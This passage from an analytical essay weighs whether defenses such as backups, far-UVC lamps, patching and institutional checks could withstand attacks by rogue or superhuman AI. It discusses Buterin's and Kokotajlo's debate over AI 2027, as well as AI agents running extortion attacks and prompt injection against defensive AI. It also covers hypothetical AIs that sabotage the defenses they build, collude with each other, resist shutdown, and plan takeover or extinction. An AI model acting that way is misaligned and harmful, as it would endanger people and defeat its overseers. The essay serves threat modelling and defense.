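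| Average time between successful attacks | One 10-day rebuild | Ten one-day stages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 10.2 days | 10.0 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 10.5 days |
| 3 days | 81 days | 12 days |

Occasional attacks barely delay a rebuild done in a single stage, but an attack every three days makes it take eight times as long. Dividing the work into stages prevents most of this delay. SANS and E-ISAC similarly recommend running a damaged grid as islands that staff can restore in a reasonable time. The delay calculation assumes that attacks keep succeeding at the same rate, but in practice staff can often close the route an attacker used.

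Locking the attacker out can take a long time. Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that JLR called in about 30,000 employees to reset their passwords in person, because an intruder who controlled an account could have reset its password remotely. JLR's then head of security said his team did not rush the recovery because it wanted to rule out a follow-on attack.

Human attackers often give their victims time to recover. SANS and E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) covers the December 2016 attack on Ukraine's power system, which came a year after the first. Criminals who want a ransom also have a reason to leave once they are paid. But a victim can't buy off an attacker who wants only to cause damage. Muncaster's *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) reports that JLR's attackers seemingly never demanded a ransom.

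An AI agent doesn't get tired and might have no use for a ransom. It could keep looking for new ways in while staff worked long shifts to repair the damage from its last attack. *The ascent of autonomous attacks and the race to contain them*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security consultant, describes a case disclosed in July 2026 in which an AI agent ran an extortion attack from start to finish. The agent changed its approach when an action failed, and it destroyed data. Paying a ransom can't restore destroyed data, so a victim in that position needs an offline backup.

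AI could also make it easier to attack many targets at once. In Ukraine, several people operated the breakers remotely, so attacking more companies at once would have taken more people. An AI could run more copies of itself instead, if it had enough computing power. If it attacked 50 power companies on the same day, few would have spare parts or repair crews to lend to the others.

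## Whether actor-agnostic defenses hold against a more capable AI

Researchers have tested germicidal lamps against microbes, and backups and secure software against human hackers and today's AI agents. A far more capable AI could attack in ways that none of those tests covered. Defenders would also have better AI by then, so the outcome depends largely on whether their defenses improve as quickly as the attacks.

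### Buterin's response to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might develop over the next five years. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and, in mid-2030, decides that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

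In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 have roughly today's defenses. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings.

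Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles might infect 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing 15 by 18 gives about 0.8 new infections per case, so the outbreak would shrink. But Buterin's overall range starts at a factor of 10, which would leave 1.5 new infections per case and a growing outbreak.

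Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with a good enough AI can find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Some bugs would remain, mostly in unimportant programs or where people's intentions are hard to specify. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't secure critical code, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

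He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests, to protect them against manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that looks for scams and rumours. A superhuman persuader would then have to persuade a person advised by an AI only slightly less capable than itself.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he doesn't expect these defenses to give people a clean victory. Suppose such an AI values its current position at 80, a complete takeover at 100 and defeat at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80 percent, so defenses that cut the chance from 95 to 70 percent would deter it. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to lose and might attack anyway.

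### Time to deploy and access to comparable AI

Buterin says his defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. It also must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

Buterin's argument also depends on having time and widely shared technology. He thinks the argument becomes stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and he supports slowing progress toward it. He considers defense unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he wants capable AI to spread, partly through open-weight models.

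Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that more time would help and that hostility to open models carries risks. But he expects the leading company to merge with its rivals or drive them out of business before they can build defenses. He fears that even an aligned AI would lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and the extra work of aligning it might delay that company by more than three months.

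Tom Davidson, replying on the same forum, thought a six-month gap seemed fine because both a takeover and the installation of physical defenses would take years. The disagreement depends on how fast AI improves. If a decade of progress took one year, as in the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. That lead would matter most for defenses nobody has invented yet, whereas for far-UVC lamps, which already exist, the time needed to make and install them matters more.

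Defenders could also win in the long run but lose before then. Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, accepts in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI may one day check every line of code and repair flaws before attackers can use them, but argues that offensive abilities are currently growing faster than defensive ones.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue waiting for repair. If eight new flaws appear each week at random times and defenders can repair ten, about four are open on average in a simple model of this kind. If AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, about four flaws are still open, but each for less time. If attackers also exploit open flaws four times as fast, weekly break-ins quadruple. If only the attackers speed up, 32 flaws appear each week and the backlog grows by 22 a week. Defenders therefore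 have to speed up more than attackers to keep break-ins from rising.

Defenders with capable AI may not use it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also said that even after Covid-19, governments had not invested heavily in fast preventive defenses. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic began searching important software for flaws before attackers had exploited most of them. However, the large majority of its findings still have no patch.

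### One open route

According to *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025), attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed continuously, everywhere, and without interrupting normal work. Having many routes helps an attacker in the same way as having many attempts, and if defenders secure only 19 of 20 routes, the AI can choose the one they neglected.

Contests between AI agents suggest that attackers don't always have the advantage. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents attacked and defended computer systems against live opponents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that in 23 such contests, defending agents patched 54.3 percent of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defense also had to keep the service running or prevent every intrusion.

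Finding no significant difference in 23 contests doesn't show that the two sides are equal, so the results don't establish the equilibrium that *Certifying Ghosts* describes. The contests also lasted 15 minutes, too short for many attacks to finish, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face had several days. The results do show that defending agents can compete when conditions are equal, but hospitals with old equipment and few staff are at a disadvantage.

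Attackers also face a version of the same problem, because a long plan can fail at any step and defenders need to stop only one. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, who assessed ways to strike a rogue AI worldwide, describes four steps an AI would have to complete to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all four would be about 6 percent.

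An AI could respond by preparing several plans. The forum commenter Viliam imagines an AI that sells filters designed to let a particular virus through. It also makes preparing for disasters seem foolish, keeps a list of people who prepare anyway, and combines the virus with poisoned water and drones. This would defeat a defender who relied on lamps alone. But each extra attack needs its own materials and preparations, which give people more chances to notice. Some defenses also block many attacks at once. Clean air, for example, protects against thousands of possible airborne pathogens, so an AI would need a different kind of attack, not just a new virus.

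### Persuasion, purchase and lawful influence

Software patches and ultraviolet lamps don't prevent an AI from doing things that are legal, such as buying a laboratory, lobbying for a law or advising a president. An AI also doesn't need to break into a power station if the owner already uses it to run the station.

Kokotajlo thinks a takeover would probably begin as it does in *AI 2027*, where the US government and the company that built the misaligned AI already trust it. The AI is better than any person at politics and persuasion, and by the time it attacks, it controls robot armies that American and Chinese factories have built. Kokotajlo points out that France could make its power grid and networks immune to hacking and still lose the war.

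Buterin proposes dividing power before this happens. Police and defense forces could use locally developed, open-source technology instead of depending on one supplier. Lukas Finnveden doubts that American police forces could resist a national military run by AI, but he thinks the government might buy military AI from several companies. Kokotajlo expects the government to skip such precautions, because they would slow it down in a race with China and it would already believe that its main AI was safe.

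Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about AI advisers. Buterin thinks it could be enough at first to protect the main decision-makers, many of whom already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo asks who would supply a trustworthy adviser almost as capable as the leading AI. In his scenario, the only close competitor is a Chinese company whose AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

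Institutions can also limit what a persuaded person can do. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one official, and three must independently approve a decision, its chance of persuading all three is 0.8 percent. If all three rely on the same AI for advice, the chance could be close to 20 percent. This protection works regardless of the AI's goals, but only while officials have independent sources of information and the authority to refuse.

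### An AI that does not need a habitable world

Human attackers usually want to survive their own attack, and countries that invent a weapon usually have to develop a defense against it because rivals will copy it. Cullen O'Keefe points out in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that an AI might never need a defense against a weapon that harms only living things. If an AI made the air unbreathable, for example, people would need sealed shelters and most would probably die, while the AI might hardly be affected.

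Vermeer's team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone and concluded that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not be enough. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be able to rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could come close to 100 percent, but the AI would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves.

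The team worried more about powerful greenhouse gases. A few hundred megatons could make the planet uninhabitable, and far-UVC lamps and wastewater surveillance would do nothing to prevent that. However, producing 300 megatons over 10 years would require making about 82,000 tonnes a day. People could probably detect and stop production on that scale, as long as they still controlled the factories or could shut them down. Vermeer recommends restricting such gases and reducing the number of nuclear weapons, which would make these attacks harder no matter who planned them.

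AI Impacts, a research group, notes that current AI systems depend on power plants that people run, so an AI that killed everyone would eventually lose power. This resembles what Nye calls entanglement, where an attack hurts the attacker's own interests. This dependence restrains only an AI that tries to keep itself running, and only until machines can maintain the plants.

Estimates of when AI might be able to do without people differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks a population of AIs able to survive and grow indefinitely without people could plausibly exist within 5 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee tells her it might never happen. They discuss the limits of today's robots and the practical knowledge that workers have never written down. If Cotra is right, societies may have less than a decade to prepare.

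An AI that still needs people, for example to staff power stations, could seize power without killing them. Its dependence on their work gives it no reason to leave elected governments in charge.

### Defensive AI that fails or changes sides

Many future defenses would themselves rely on AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says defense will need "powerful, aligned AI", partly to stop rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

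*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate current defensive AI through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the AI reads. It also cites research on attackers who slip new flaws into seemingly helpful repairs. Automated defenses caught only around 62 percent of these repairs, and attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending.

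A misaligned AI could also sabotage the defenses it builds. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to develop a defense that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. He adds that having hundreds of AI companies might not solve the problem, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models could share a flaw.

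Davidson suggests that the company could test its AI for sabotage by asking it and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could openly fund many impressive defenses while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that employees would never agree on whether this was sabotage or a reasonable difference in priorities. Finnveden objected that a united company could put considerable pressure on its AI. Kokotajlo accepted the point but said he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where only a few employees were worried.

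Finnveden also expects that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could expose the others in exchange for a deal with people, and that people can back their promises with legal institutions. The commenter GideonF pointed out that an AI might prefer a human offer of 80 percent of future resources to the one-third share it would get by conspiring with two other AIs. Thane Ruthenis thought such a deal would be worthless, because people couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them for checking its promises. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much, even if doing so would save them.

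Some defenses avoid most of these problems because they don't need AI to operate. An engineer can measure a lamp's light with a meter, even if an AI designed the lamp. Staff can test a manual breaker by opening and closing it. People can still miss a hidden fault, but these devices are much easier to check than an AI that decides which network traffic to allow. It therefore makes sense to use AI to design and manufacture simple defenses that operate without it.

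### The critique of naive defensive acceleration

Some critics of defensive acceleration worry more about wars between states than about superhuman AI. An essay from the newsletter The Course Correct criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mainly requires developing defensive technologies faster. It argues that these technologies probably won't provide much deterrence or do much to prevent great powers from using AI and biotechnology in war.

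The essay measures the balance between attack and defense by comparing their costs. In its invented example, Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of neighbouring Nationplace as Nationplace would spend defending that half. To seize the whole country, Countryland would only have to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace has too few people to defend all its territory. A stronger defense of one half might therefore lead Countryland to attempt a larger conquest.

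The balance also depends on who attacks. Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what it would cost to defend, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3/1 × 1/6, or 1:2, so both countries have a comparative advantage in attacking. Countryland then builds walls that change the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. The combined ratio becomes 3:1, and both countries now do better by defending.

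But a third country, Stateground, has a contagious biological weapon that it never dared to use because the disease might spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls would now keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can attack. The walls have therefore made this war more likely, even though they reduced the risk of the other one.

Similarly, a government that secretly vaccinated its own population against a pathogen would have less reason to fear releasing it. Cleaner air and vaccines that every country can use carry less of this risk because they also protect the potential victims. The risk is also smaller with a rogue AI, which can't catch a disease and so never had that reason for restraint.

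A favourable cost ratio may also fail to protect a small country from a large one. If an attack costs three times as much as the defense, an attacker with 10 times the defender's budget can still afford it. The essay therefore recommends putting more effort into alliances, investigating risks and stopping dangerous groups before they attack.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replies that societies hunt murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armor. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, but he thinks the most powerful AIs at any time must be aligned, whatever other defenses exist.

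The Course Correct accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biotechnology, and that the defender is easy to identify in cases such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen. Its case against relying on defensive acceleration elsewhere rests mainly on an invented conflict and on research about conventional and nuclear war. The essay gives governments good reason to consider how rivals will react to a new defense, but it doesn't show that better software or cleaner air would make war more likely.

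### Today's agents, peers and a far superior AI

For an agent at today's level, the objection that an attacker needs only one open route matters most in computer security, where attempts take little effort and patches come late. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown.

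That assessment dates from February. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were already good at gaining access, though they still ran on OpenAI's hardware. Patching, separate credentials and offline backups would limit the damage from such agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that critical industries are slow to adopt defensive AI because they have no standard way to check its quality, whereas attackers don't need one.

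An AI on par with human organisations could plan and work about as well as a large company or an intelligence agency. The blog Cold Takes argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still defeat people if the AIs worked together and had greater numbers and more resources. At this level, all the objections apply to some extent. The AI could run a business, recruit helpers and attack many places at once. If it could also maintain its own machines, it might no longer need people.

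Buterin's case is also most convincing here, because defenders could have AI of similar ability. Deploying defenses early would matter a great deal, since a peer AI could exploit every year that hospitals and power companies remained unprepared. It would still need materials, factories and time, and people could interrupt its plans at any of these points. The critique of naive defensive acceleration applies here too, because a peer AI could ally with a state or provoke a war between two states.

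Against a far superior AI, the objections about lawful influence and untrustworthy defensive AI are the hardest to answer. Such an AI might control the companies that make the defenses, and people might be unable to tell good advice from sabotage. Demski expects it to find a better way of killing people than anyone can now imagine, so defending against each known threat may not be enough. Cody Albert makes the same point about *AI 2027*, which could describe only an attack that people can understand.

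The argument that a more capable AI could use attacks we can't imagine is hard to test, and it would apply to any defense. Even a superintelligence would need energy and materials, and its attacks would take time. Kokotajlo himself suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the quick massacre in *AI 2027*, although he still expects the AI to win. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing step by step who builds the defenses and how a trusted but misaligned AI fails to take over. A forum user called shanzson later wrote one inspired by Buterin's essay.

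Buterin argues that people can still influence how far ahead the leading AI gets. If they slow its development and spread defensive technology first, it may face many independent defenders with nearly equal tools. Lamps and backup generators could save some lives but would probably not stop a takeover if people gave one AI control of the armies, factories and security software.
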